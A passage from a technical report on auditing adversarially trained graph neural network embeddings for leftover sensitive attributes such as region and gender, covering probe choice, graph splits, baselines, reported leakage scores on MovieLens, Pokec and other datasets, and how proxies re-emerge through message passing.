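The problem persists in recent work. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity. Their adversary tried to predict the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset, and it took five training steps for every two of the encoder's. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as expected when removal works, but a logistic regression on the frozen vectors still recovered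 considerable information about these attributes. A stronger adversary usually reduced this, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The more plausible is that some attributes are correlated with age, so keeping them helps the encoder predict age. The other, limited adversary capacity, seems unlikely because the adversary was much larger than the probe.

### The audit, step by step

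An audit replaces the adversary's score with probes that the encoder has never trained against:

1. Freeze the encoder and save the embeddings that other people will receive.
2. Split the nodes into sets for training, tuning and testing the probes, and keep linked nodes on the same side as far as possible.
3. Train probes of rising capacity on the saved embeddings.
4. Train another probe that also takes the neighbours' embeddings.
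5. Run the same tests on floors, which show what guessing achieves, and on ceilings, which show what there was to remove.
6. Repeat everything with new random seeds and new splits.
7. Report the AUC with an interval, next to ΔSP, ΔEO and performance on the main task.

### Which embeddings to freeze

An audit's results apply only to the vectors it tests. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained a language model to summarise hospital records against an adversary that predicted the patient's race from five equally common groups. The adversary used the vector that the model computes at the last word of its input. A probe on that vector was right 20.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe on the average of the vectors for all the words, which companies often store for search, was right about 32% of the time.

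A GNN produces a vector for each node after every round of message passing, and a company might store any of these vectors. Auditing only those from the last round doesn't measure what the earlier ones reveal.

When the freeze happens also matters. Liu and colleagues found that another 800 training steps raised the linear probe's accuracy from 20.3% to 22.7%. The two intervals overlap slightly, so this is only moderate evidence of a rebound. A designer can choose the stopping point by probing a validation set, as Liu and colleagues did, but must then report the result on people outside that set.

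### Splitting a graph

A random split works for ordinary data sets, but in a graph it lets a probe use information about the training users to predict the attributes of the test users. Suppose we train a probe on a random half of the Pokec-z users and test it on the other half. Users have 26 friends on average, so almost every test user has friends in the training half. Message passing gives friends similar embeddings, so a flexible probe can find the training user with the most similar embedding, who is often a friend, and copy that user's region. Copying a friend's region usually gives the right answer even without an embedding.

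*Refnd* (2026) documents the same problem in data on peptides (short chains of amino acids). A random split left many test sequences almost identical to a training sequence, and this overlap explained differences in measured performance. *Network Report* (2022) warns that such leaks are likely whenever researchers train and test on a single network.

One remedy is to divide the graph into communities, put each community entirely in one set, and drop training users who have a friend in the test set. Complete separation is rarely possible, because after two rounds of message passing, two users' embeddings can depend on the same person if they are up to four links apart. On Pokec, that probably includes nearly everyone.

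The right split also depends on the attacker. If the attacker knows the regions of users scattered across the whole network, the random split's higher score is the relevant one. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020), the attacker learns from a separate part of the graph and applies the result to the target users, which is closer to the community split. Running both splits shows how much of the probe's success depends on knowing the regions of nearby users.

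Test users' regions must also stay out of the encoder's training. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) notes that held-out labels can reach node embeddings through message passing, and requires every method to use the same fixed split. For FairGNN, the 200 users whose regions trained the adversary should be tested separately, because the encoder may hide region better for them than for everyone else. One reason to expect this is that Elazar and Goldberg's new tweets leaked more than the original ones.

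### Which probes to train

The first step is to rescale every coordinate to the same spread. Most probes penalize large weights, so they could miss a coordinate like the earlier 0.001 × s.

The next probes to train are logistic regression, then neural networks with one or more hidden layers, then other kinds of model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the highest AUC among the five. The probe should be at least as strong as the training adversary. Song and Shmatikov found far more leakage than an earlier study of the same kind of training, and they attribute the difference to that study's logistic regression probe, which was weaker than its adversary.

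Adding capacity to the probe improves its accuracy only up to a point. In Wang and Zhao's image study, a one-layer network guessed gender from a classifier's outputs with 68.8% accuracy, and networks with two or four layers reached 70.5% to 71.0%. Cutting the four-layer network's training data to a quarter lowered its accuracy to 68.5%, so having too few labels can understate leakage as much as using a weak probe.

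No kind of probe is always the strongest. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used three kinds of probe to test a method for removing an attribute from text vectors. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the first row is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

| Probe | Biographies | Tweets, mention task | Tweets, mood task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
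| Neural network, 4 layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

The nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the attribute of the most similar training examples, found the most leakage on the first two datasets and the least on the third. On the mention task, running only the neural network probe would have shown a leak of 3 points instead of 7.

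Reporting the highest test score among many probes biases the leakage estimate upward. If ten probes are all useless, the best one will still score somewhat above 0.5 on a finite test set by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the best probe on the tuning set and report its result on the test set, or widen the confidence interval to account for the number of probes tried.

The neighbour probe either takes a user's own embedding together with the average of their friends' embeddings, or is a GNN that runs on the embeddings. A later section explains why friends' embeddings help. The attacker in *MAPPING* (2024) is a GNN of this kind, which uses the features, the links, the main-task labels and a few known attributes. This attacker's success needs to be compared with that of an attacker that has only the links, because the links alone reveal region.

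### Floors and ceilings

The larger region has 65% of the Pokec-z users, so a probe with 66% accuracy shows almost no leakage. This imbalance doesn't inflate AUC or balanced accuracy.

A second baseline comes from shuffling the attribute among users and retraining the probe, as Paul and colleagues did. A score above 0.5 on shuffled labels indicates a fault in the audit, such as choosing the best probe on the test set. This test can't detect contamination between linked nodes, because shuffling also removes the tendency of friends to share a region.

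If the goal is protection, the baseline should be what an attacker could infer without the model. In *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) compared attacks that query a GNN to ordinary methods for filling in missing values, and found that the GNN generally revealed little more. Their attackers saw only the model's outputs, so the result doesn't cover attackers who have embeddings. The neighbour probe still needs the same kind of baseline. To show that the embeddings add risk, it should beat a model that has the same friendships and known regions but no embeddings.

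Ceilings show how much there was to remove. Three are useful:

- a probe on the raw profiles (an AUC of 0.69 for region on Pokec-z, in Dai and Wang's test)
- a GNN trained directly to predict region from the profiles and friendships (0.80)
- the same probes on the embeddings of a model trained without an adversary.

The probe's result on a model trained without the adversary can completely change the interpretation. Liu and colleagues reduced the probe's score to 20.3%, but the same probe reached only 23.0% on the model trained without the adversary. The adversary therefore lowered the score by only 2.7 points on that vector, where there was little to remove.

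### Seeds and intervals

Adversarial training can produce very different encoders on different runs, so an audit of one encoder describes only that encoder. Results also depend on the data split. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) probes node embeddings for main-task labels, and one method's average advantage over a simple baseline ranged from 2.95 to 5.72 points across ten random splits of the same small graph. On other graphs, differences close to zero changed sign from one split to the next. The paper first averages over model seeds within each split, so that seeds sharing a split aren't counted as independent tests.

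Sampling error sets a limit on what the audit can detect. If the probe is useless and the test set has n₁ people from one group and n₀ from the other, the standard error of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

Under random guessing, the AUC on a test set of 100 NBA players, split evenly between the two sensitive groups, has a standard error of 0.058. The 95% interval extends 0.11 on either side of 0.5, so an audit of this size can't distinguish an AUC of 0.6 from guessing. With 10,000 Pokec-z users, the interval extends only about 0.012.

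The formula assumes that users are independent, but users who are friends are not. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem because one patient can have several records, so they resampled whole patients. For a graph, the equivalent is to resample whole communities.

### What to report

The AUC translates into the attacker's advantage, and so into a statement about decisions. If the advantage is d, then at any cut-off the share of northerners above it exceeds the share of southerners above it by at most d. This caps the AUC at 1 − (1 − d)²/2, and rearranging gives

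$$\text{Adv} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$$

A probe with an AUC of 0.80 therefore means that the advantage is at least 0.37, so some classifier on the embeddings would have a ΔSP of at least 37 points. A low AUC doesn't rule out a large advantage, though. With the four clusters, the best linear AUC was 0.5, but a linear rule had an advantage of 0.5. The balanced accuracy at the best cut-off is also worth reporting, with the cut-off chosen on the tuning set.

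The fairness gaps and main-task performance belong in the same table as the probe's accuracy. Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, report a simple probe's accuracy on node embeddings alongside two fairness gaps and main-task accuracy, over several splits. Together, these measures can distinguish cases that look the same on any one.

| Result | Likely meaning |
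|---|---|
| All probes at the floor, unprotected model well above it | Training removed what these probes can find. |
| All probes at the floor, unprotected model there too | There was little to remove, or the test set is too small. |
| Logistic regression at the floor, neural network above it | The attribute remains in a non-linear form. A linear adversary is one likely cause. |
| Own-embedding probes at the floor, neighbour probe above a model with links only | An attacker with friends' embeddings can still infer the attribute. |
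| Probes high, ΔSP near zero | The current classifier makes equal decisions, but another one on the same embeddings might not. |
| Probes at the floor, ΔSP large | The probes are too weak, or the classifier has another input. |
| Probes at the floor, main task also near guessing | The encoder may be giving everyone nearly the same embedding. |

The check in the sixth row takes little effort, because the task classifier is itself a probe. If its ΔSP is 20 points, using its predictions to guess region gives a balanced accuracy of 60%, so an audit that found only 52% underestimated the leakage.

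Parikh and colleagues add a probe that many audits leave out, which tries to predict group membership only among people with the same true label. They tested it on Dutch census records after deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. Their method for making embeddings independent of the group doesn't use an adversary.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Independent embeddings |
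|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC, everyone | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Probe AUC, within a label | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ΔSP (points) | 30 | 1 |
| Gap in equalised odds (points) | 5 | 31 |
| AUC on the main task | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The embeddings had become nearly independent of the group overall, but the group was as easy to guess as before among people with the same label, and the gap in error rates had grown sixfold. This is the conflict between independence and equal error rates described earlier. An auditor using only the first probe would have judged the removal a success, while the second probe reveals the conflict before anyone trains a classifier.

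### How far a null result reaches

When every probe scores at the floor, the result applies only to the probes, number of labels and users tested. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) states that its method protects only against linear adversaries. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended the method to kernels, which let a linear method draw curved boundaries. It protected against attackers who used the same kernel as the defender, but attackers with other non-linear models still recovered gender. A probe from the same family as the training adversary is therefore the least likely to detect what the embeddings still reveal.

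*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports the best result from ten probes for each method (three neural networks with different seeds and seven support vector machines with different settings). It concludes that earlier adversaries had failed mainly because they were hard to train, and that the information was still there. An auditor's probe can miss information for the same reason. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to translate protected vectors into those of an unprotected model, then trained their probe on the translation. Its accuracy at predicting race from the vectors of face photographs rose from 53.3% to 59.4%, compared with 62.2% on the unprotected vectors and 42.5% from guessing. The translation was computed from the protected vectors alone, so they contained information that the direct probe had missed.

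Some encoders allow a guarantee that holds against every probe. Parikh and colleagues use reversible encoders called normalising flows. From an estimate of how each group's data are distributed, they can calculate the highest balanced accuracy that any attacker could reach, though this limit is only as reliable as the estimate. An ordinary GNN isn't reversible, so its designers can't calculate the limit this way and have to rely on probes.

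## What audits of adversarially trained graph models found

Researchers have probed adversarially trained graph models on film ratings, knowledge graphs, citation networks and friendship networks. On film ratings, several encoders hid gender almost completely, but usually with a large loss of rating accuracy. On most of the other graphs, probes could still recover the sensitive attribute.

### Hiding gender in film ratings

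Most of these studies use MovieLens-1M, which has about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, roughly 70% of them men. The model predicts the rating, from one to five points, that a user will give a film. The attributes to hide are gender, age band and occupation. The usual score for the main task is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical error in rating points that gives extra weight to large errors. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.12, so a model that always predicts the average rating has an RMSE of about 1.12.

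In 2019, Bose and Hamilton ran the earliest of these audits. Their encoder learns 30 numbers for each user and does no message passing. They trained it against nine-layer adversaries at λ = 1,000, froze it, and trained new classifiers with the same nine-layer design on 90% of the users. On the remaining 10%, the AUC for gender was 0.712 without an adversary and 0.511 with adversaries for all three attributes. The RMSE for predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01. They describe this increase as roughly 10%, but it is 17%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over predicting the average rating.

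The AUC of 0.511 is weaker evidence of protection than it looks. With only about 600 users in the test set, a useless probe's AUC has a standard error of about 0.026, so the result also fits a true value of 0.55. The probe could also have missed a faint trace of gender. On the protected embeddings, it predicted the age band correctly for 31.3% of users, while always guessing the most common band would be right for 36.7%. This suggests that the probe, a nine-layer network, overfitted its 5,400 or so training users, rather than that the embeddings were better protected.

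Another result from the same experiment suggests the adversaries removed more than their target attributes. When the only adversary was trained to predict age, the AUC for gender still fell to 0.541, almost as low as the 0.532 reached with a gender adversary. Bose and Hamilton suggest that the attributes are correlated. Another possible cause is that such a large λ removes information of every kind, which would fit the rise in rating error.

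On Reddit, where the attributes were whether a user had commented in certain communities, the probes still did slightly better than guessing. For combinations of attributes the model had not trained on, the probes' average AUC was 0.569 with 20 hidden communities and 0.519 with 50.

Liao and colleagues repeated the MovieLens test in 2021 with encoders that do pass messages. They used ChebNet, a GNN that can reach several links away in one round, and GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. Each cell below gives the probe's AUC for gender and then the RMSE, both averaged over five runs.

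| Encoder | Adversary's loss | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet | cross-entropy | 0.707 / 0.852 | 0.642 / 0.881 | 0.532 / 1.280 |
| ChebNet | Wasserstein | 0.707 / 0.852 | 0.605 / 0.872 | 0.526 / 1.258 |
| GraphSAGE | cross-entropy | 0.735 / 0.849 | 0.680 / 0.866 | 0.683 / 0.900 |
| GraphSAGE | Wasserstein | 0.734 / 0.849 | 0.715 / 0.893 | 0.516 / 0.970 |

The paper's introduction reports that the method cuts a gender attacker's AUC by 10% for a 3% loss on the main task, which matches the first row at λ = 0.5. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so it is fairer to compare the attacker's margin above chance, which fell from 0.207 to 0.142. By that measure, the adversary removed about a third of the leak. By the conversion in the previous section, an AUC of 0.642 means some classifier on these embeddings would have a ΔSP of at least 15 points.

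At λ = 4, ChebNet hides gender almost completely, but its RMSE is worse than that of predicting the average rating for every film. This loss of accuracy is much larger than the slow, steady decline that Liao and colleagues describe when they discuss λ. GraphSAGE with the Wasserstein loss is the strongest evidence for adversarial removal in this table. It hides gender as well as ChebNet does and keeps a little over half of its RMSE advantage over predicting the average. With cross-entropy, GraphSAGE leaked as much at λ = 4 as at λ = 0.5. The choice of encoder and loss therefore matters at least as much as λ.

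*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (2021) achieved near-complete removal with the smallest loss of accuracy. It passes a recommender's finished embeddings through small filter networks trained against four-layer adversaries. With a GCN recommender, the AUC for gender fell from 0.704 to 0.504 and the RMSE rose from 0.856 to 0.907. On Last.fm, a music service, the AUC fell only from 0.570 to 0.535, but the RMSE hardly changed (0.703 to 0.707).

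These results depend on a linear probe, which is weaker than the adversary that trained the filters. A linear probe can miss an attribute completely, as with the four clusters, so the 0.504 is evidence only that the filters removed what a linear model can find. The results also show that removing that much need not ruin the ratings, which the other two studies had left in doubt.

### Why one method scored 0.511, 0.518 and 0.678

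Liao and colleagues also re-ran Bose and Hamilton's method on MovieLens and found an AUC for gender of 0.678, far above the original 0.511. *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* re-ran it too, and found 0.518 with an adversary for gender alone and 0.539 with adversaries for all three attributes. The gap between 0.678 and 0.511 is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

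The rating errors suggest a better explanation. The RMSE was 1.01 in the original, 0.920 in the rerun that found 0.518, and 0.874 in the rerun that found 0.678. The last rerun lost very little rating accuracy, as one would expect if its adversary had little influence on the encoder. Liao and colleagues say that the method "does not allow tradeoff tuning" and report a single setting. But Bose and Hamilton's objective includes a weight λ, which they varied on this dataset. As λ increased, their probe's AUC fell and the RMSE rose. The 0.678 probably comes from one mild setting of a method that can remove more.

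The probes also differ. Bose and Hamilton's nine-layer classifier trained for 200 passes over the data, and Liao and colleagues' attackers trained for 30. Both reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 on unprotected embeddings, so they are comparable when the signal is strong. On protected embeddings, where the signal is faint, an overfitted probe could underestimate the leakage. The linear probe in the other rerun reached only 0.66 on a simple unprotected recommender, so its 0.518 may be somewhat low too.

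I expect an audit with one set of probes would put the true figure for the original settings somewhat above 0.511 and well below 0.678, but none of these three studies included such an audit.

The rerun's leakage of 0.678, at an RMSE of 0.874, is still useful for comparing methods with similar rating error. ChebNet with the Wasserstein loss leaked less (0.605 at an RMSE of 0.872), and GraphSAGE with cross-entropy leaked about the same (0.680 at 0.866). So message passing with an adversary isn't reliably better or worse than Bose and Hamilton's simpler encoder.

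### When the main task needs the attribute

Gender is only loosely related to how people rate films, but in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things, the hidden attribute can be closely related to the task. Bose and Hamilton tested this on Freebase15k-237, which has 14,940 entities. The model predicted missing links between entities, and the adversaries tried to predict three common type labels, such as whether an entity has been nominated for an award.

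Without an adversary, the probes reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. With all three adversaries together, they still reached 0.77 to 0.81, so an attacker could label entities with a balanced accuracy of at least 66%. The mean rank, which is the average position of the correct answer in the model's list, worsened from 285 to 542. Training a separate encoder against each adversary left about the same leak (0.81 to 0.82), but the mean rank worsened only to 320. Removing the three labels together therefore worsened the mean rank much more than removing them separately, with little extra protection.

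Liao and colleagues used the same graph with a real GNN, and their attacker tried to predict the 50 most frequent labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, fell only from 0.682 to 0.641 at λ = 1 and to 0.630 at λ = 1.5, a total drop of about 8%. Over the same range, the adversary lowered link prediction by about 9%, from 0.351 to 0.319 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

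The results are worse on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to predict missing citations while hiding each paper's subject. The table lists the AUC for citation prediction, then the attacker's F1 score. Random guessing among the six subjects gives an F1 of about 0.16.

| Encoder (cross-entropy adversary) | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.867 / 0.785 | 0.694 / 0.731 | 0.500 / 0.652 |
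| Attention network | 0.896 / 0.789 | 0.553 / 0.273 | 0.505 / 0.168 |

At λ = 1.5, the GCN's embeddings are useless for predicting citations but still reveal the subject of most papers, so poor performance on the main task doesn't show that the attribute has been removed. The attention network's embeddings did stop revealing the subject, but only once they were no longer useful. The attackers were single-layer message-passing networks that could use the embeddings of linked papers, which makes this a harder test than the one on MovieLens. The results don't include an encoder without an adversary, so they don't show how much information about the subject the mildest setting had already removed.

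A paper's subject and its citations are so closely related that hiding one must conflict somewhat with predicting the other, as the error bounds in the second section imply. Other failures can't be explained this way. On the graph of English word meanings, where raising λ made the hidden attributes easier to recover, the F1 score for a word's part of speech fell from 0.822 to 0.607 at λ = 1 but was 0.705 at λ = 1.5.

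### Friendship networks

GNNs on homophilous friendship networks motivate most of this work but have the fewest leakage scores. The clearest scores come from Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 applied Bose and Hamilton's adversaries to models of the two Pokec graphs. The models predicted friendships from 16-dimensional embeddings, while the adversaries tried to predict region, gender and age together. Wang and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the users and tested it on the rest. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

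| Graph and model | Attribute | No adversary | With adversaries | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, attention network | Region | 82.0 | 72.2 | 49.7 |
| Pokec-z, attention network | Gender | 62.3 | 58.4 | 49.2 |
| Pokec-n, node2vec | Region | 86.9 | 84.2 | 49.9 |
| Pokec-n, node2vec | Gender | 52.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

Node2vec learns embeddings from random walks along the links, without message passing. On Pokec-n, its embeddings barely revealed gender, so the adversary had little to remove. Region remained almost as easy to predict from the embeddings after adversarial training as before.

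Chance accuracy for predicting region on Pokec-z is unclear. About 65% of the users live in one region, so an unweighted logistic regression on random embeddings should guess that region and score about 65%. The score of 49.7% suggests that the probe weighted the two regions equally. If so, the 72.2% is a balanced accuracy, and some classifier on the protected embeddings would have a ΔSP of at least 44 points. If not, the probe was only about seven points better than always guessing the larger region. Region leaks either way, because with more than 13,000 test users the sampling error is below half a point. A stronger probe would probably have found more leakage.

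Wang and colleagues also measured how highly the model ranked a user's real friends among 100 candidates. They write that the adversarial method left this ranking "seriously compromised" on Pokec-z and MovieLens. They were promoting their own method, which uses no adversary, and each score in the table is for one chosen adversary weight. But when they varied that weight on Pokec-z, less leakage again came with worse predictions.

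For FairGNN, the most widely used adversarial method for graphs, Dai and Wang trained no probe on the embeddings. Surma and colleagues did so in 2025, on the NBA data and both Pokec graphs, with a GCN, GraphSAGE and an attention network. They tracked two attributes with a simple probe such as logistic regression:

- **The fairness attribute** is the one FairGNN tries to remove: region on Pokec, and whether a player comes from the United States on NBA.
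- **The privacy attribute** is one that FairGNN never trains against: gender on Pokec, and age in four bands on NBA.

With the GCN, FairGNN narrowed the fairness gaps without losing accuracy or leaking more of the privacy attribute. With the other two encoders, improving one of these worsened another. Over a range of penalty weights, adversarial training had no significant overall effect on how well the probe predicted the privacy attribute. Embeddings can be independent of region and still contain gender, so this doesn't show that removal failed, but it does mean that removing region doesn't also remove gender.

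The result for the fairness attribute matters more, but the paper reports it less clearly. Surma and colleagues write that the probe's accuracy was consistent across models, datasets and fairness methods, which they take as a sign that the measure is robust, but they give the scores only as plots. If the probe predicted region about equally well under every method, the methods that closed the fairness gaps, including FairGNN, did so without removing region from the embeddings. That would fit the earlier argument that much of FairGNN's effect comes from its covariance penalty, which acts on predictions. I think this is the likelier reading, but a constant score could also mean that the simple probe found little to begin with.

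The same study tested a version of Bose and Hamilton's filters, with almost the opposite result. The filters reduced leakage of the privacy attribute, but accuracy fell sharply and the fairness gaps stayed wider than with most other methods. Across all the models, the more accurate ones tended to leak more of that attribute. A general loss of information would explain both findings, as it would for the age adversary on MovieLens, which also removed most of the gender signal.

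### Attacks through neighbours' embeddings

An eavesdropper might also intercept the embeddings of nodes linked to a user. On MovieLens, Liao and colleagues trained an encoder against the attacker described earlier, who sees only the embedding of a linked node, and the attack weakened as λ rose.

They then tested attacks from further away in the graph. For each user, they followed a random path that never revisited a node and gave the attacker only the embedding of the last node. With λ fixed at 0.8, embeddings further away contained less information about the user, and defending them reduced rating accuracy less. The trend was uneven, partly because a random path can end closer to the user than its length suggests.

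In MovieLens, though, every link joins a user to a film, so the attacker one link away sees a film's embedding and can at best learn that women rate the film more often than men do. In a friendship network, the neighbour is another person, who probably shares the user's region. The test's attacker also sees only one node at a time, whereas a real eavesdropper could average the embeddings of all 26 friends of a typical Pokec user. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well adversarial training would protect people whose friends' embeddings are also exposed.

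*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* trains against adversaries that see both a user's embedding and a weighted average of the embeddings of the films the user rated. A version that also covers nodes two links away lowered the AUC for predicting gender from 0.504 to 0.501 and the RMSE from 0.907 to 0.900. The paper concludes that including these nodes improves fairness, but with about 1,200 test users, an AUC difference of 0.003 is far too small to show that.

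### Inferring several attributes without the model

Most of these audits report one score per attribute, but an attacker may want to infer all the sensitive attributes and may not need embeddings to do so. Taipan, the 2026 attack by Song and Palanisamy, trains one model to predict them all, using a graph in which they are known. It then adapts the model to a target graph, where those attributes are missing, by treating the model's most confident predictions as labels. The attacker's only information about the target graph is its links and remaining features.

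In the main test, Song and Palanisamy split each graph in half and used one half as the attacker's data. On Pokec, the attributes were region, gender and age. The table gives the results on Pokec-z with GraphSAGE as the attacker's encoder.

| Attack | Average AUC | Users with all three attributes right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in proportion to each attribute's frequency | 0.50 | 18.4% |
| A separate model for each attribute | 0.83 | 49.2% |
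| Taipan | 0.80 | 56.3% |

The separate models have the higher average AUC, but Taipan predicts the complete profile correctly for more users. An audit that reported only the AUC for each attribute would therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order for someone worried about being fully identified. Users with many links and users whose neighbours share their attributes were the easiest to profile.

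The attack depends heavily on training data that resembles the target. When Song and Palanisamy trained it on Pokec-n and attacked Pokec-z, it got all three attributes right for 32% to 35% of users, against 19% for random guessing, and separate models did about as well. When they trained it on Credit, a graph of card holders, and attacked German, a graph of bank clients, the average AUC was between 0.51 and 0.54. Those scores are close to guessing, though they call the attack effective even there.

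They also tested two defences, neither of which was an adversarially trained encoder. One publishes a synthetic graph under differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide whether any one person is in the data. On Pokec-z, Taipan still got 41% to 46% of profiles right, and stronger privacy settings did not lower the figure. The other used graphs from *MAPPING*, a method that changes the features and links before any GNN trains on them. Taipan got 50.8% of profiles right on these graphs, compared with 50.1% to 56.3% on the original graph, depending on the encoder. The results table labels this defence "FairGNN", so a reader could easily mistake it for a test of Dai and Wang's method.

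Taipan shows how much an attacker with similar data can learn from Pokec without any embeddings, which is the baseline for a neighbour probe. Taipan therefore doesn't measure what adversarially trained embeddings leak.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the main leakage scores for adversarially trained models, except those from Surma and colleagues, which appear only as plots. The probes differ in strength, so a lower score in one row than in another doesn't by itself mean better protection.

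| Study | Data, attribute and model | Probe | Before | After | Floor | Cost to the main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and Hamilton, 2019 | MovieLens, gender, no message passing | Nine-layer network, AUC | 0.712 | 0.511 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.865 → 1.01 |
| Bose and Hamilton, 2019 | Freebase, three type labels, no message passing | Four-layer network, AUC | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.5 | Mean rank 285 → 542 |
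| Liao and colleagues, 2021 | MovieLens, gender, ChebNet, λ = 0.5 | Neural network, AUC | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.852 → 0.881 |
| Liao and colleagues, 2021 | MovieLens, gender, ChebNet, λ = 4 | Neural network, AUC | 0.707 | 0.532 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.852 → 1.280 |
| Liao and colleagues, 2021 | MovieLens, gender, GraphSAGE with Wasserstein loss, λ = 4 | Neural network, AUC | 0.734 | 0.516 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.849 → 0.970 |
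| *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, 2021 | MovieLens, gender, GCN | Linear, AUC | 0.704 | 0.504 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.856 → 0.907 |
| *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, 2021 | Last.fm, gender, GCN | Linear, AUC | 0.570 | 0.535 | 0.5 | RMSE 0.703 → 0.707 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Pokec-z, region, attention network | Linear, accuracy | 82.0% | 72.2% | 50% or 65% | Large loss in ranking friends |

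## How the attribute returns through features and links

The audits found that sensitive attributes often survive adversarial training. An encoder can learn an attribute from proxies, from links, or from the label it is trained to predict.

### Proxies in the German credit data

The German credit dataset covers 1,000 clients of a German bank. Each client has 27 features, including gender, loan amount and account details. The graph has 22,242 links, which join clients with similar credit accounts, so each client has about 44 neighbours on average. The task is to classify each client's credit risk as high or low, and the sensitive attribute is gender. About 80% of the links join clients of the same gender.

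Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, used this dataset to show that message passing can turn a harmless feature into a proxy. (They are a different team from the one that probed the Pokec embeddings.) For each feature x, they computed the Pearson correlation with gender s:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(x-\bar{x})(s-\bar{s})\big]}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_s}$$

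Here x̄ and s̄ are the averages and σ the standard deviations. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. ρ was computed on the raw features and again after message passing. In the six-user example from the start of this report, the correlation between skiing and region rises from 0.33 to 0.98 after one round of message passing.

On the German dataset, message passing strengthened some features' correlation with gender and weakened others'. The seventh feature was nearly unrelated to gender in the raw data but strongly correlated with it afterward, so screening only the raw features would have missed it.

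Wang and colleagues then compared two rules for deleting four features. One rule picks the four with the strongest correlation in the raw data, and the other picks the four with the strongest correlation after message passing. They trained an MLP, a GCN and a GIN, a GNN that sums the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them.

| Model | Features deleted | ΔSP (points) | ΔEO (points) | AUC on the main task |
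|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 35.2 | 25.2 | 0.741 |
| GCN | four, by raw correlation | 11.4 | 9.6 | 0.738 |
| GCN | four, by correlation after message passing | 8.3 | 6.9 | 0.728 |
| MLP | none | 29.3 | 19.4 | 0.720 |
| MLP | four, by raw correlation | 8.3 | 4.8 | 0.699 |
| MLP | four, by correlation after message passing | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.705 |
| GIN | none | 13.6 | 9.5 | 0.727 |
| GIN | four, by raw correlation | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.717 |
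| GIN | four, by correlation after message passing | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.708 |

The fall from 35.2 to 11.4 is weak evidence about hidden proxies, because the unmasked GCN had the gender column as an input and both rules deleted it. A separate test that masked one feature at a time gives better evidence. Masking only the gender column left a gap, and masking a single other feature nearly always narrowed the gap, with larger reductions for features more correlated with gender.

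The effect of message passing is measured by the difference between 11.4 and 8.3, which is small given that the unmasked GCN's ΔSP varied by about 7 points across five runs. The MLP, which does no message passing, also became slightly fairer under the second rule, so the shift in correlations can't fully explain the gain in fairness. The correlations clearly shifted on German, but the experiment doesn't establish how much unfairness the shift caused.

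The same test on Credit, a larger graph, showed no difference between the rules with either the GCN or the MLP. Credit has 30,000 credit card holders, and its links join people with similar spending and payment patterns. The correlations with age, the sensitive attribute, barely changed there.

### How much one round of averaging amplifies a proxy

Suppose a feature averages D/2 among northerners and −D/2 among southerners, with a standard deviation of 1 within each region, so that D is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. One round of message passing replaces each person's value with the average over that person and d neighbours. Let χ be the homophily, here the share of those d + 1 people who live in the person's own region.

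A northerner's new value is on average

$$\chi\cdot\tfrac{D}{2} - (1-\chi)\cdot\tfrac{D}{2} = (2\chi-1)\,\tfrac{D}{2}$$

A southerner's is the same with a minus sign, so the gap between the groups becomes (2χ − 1)D. The average of d + 1 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). Dividing the gap by this spread gives the new separation:

$$D' = (2\chi-1)\sqrt{d+1}\;\cdot D$$

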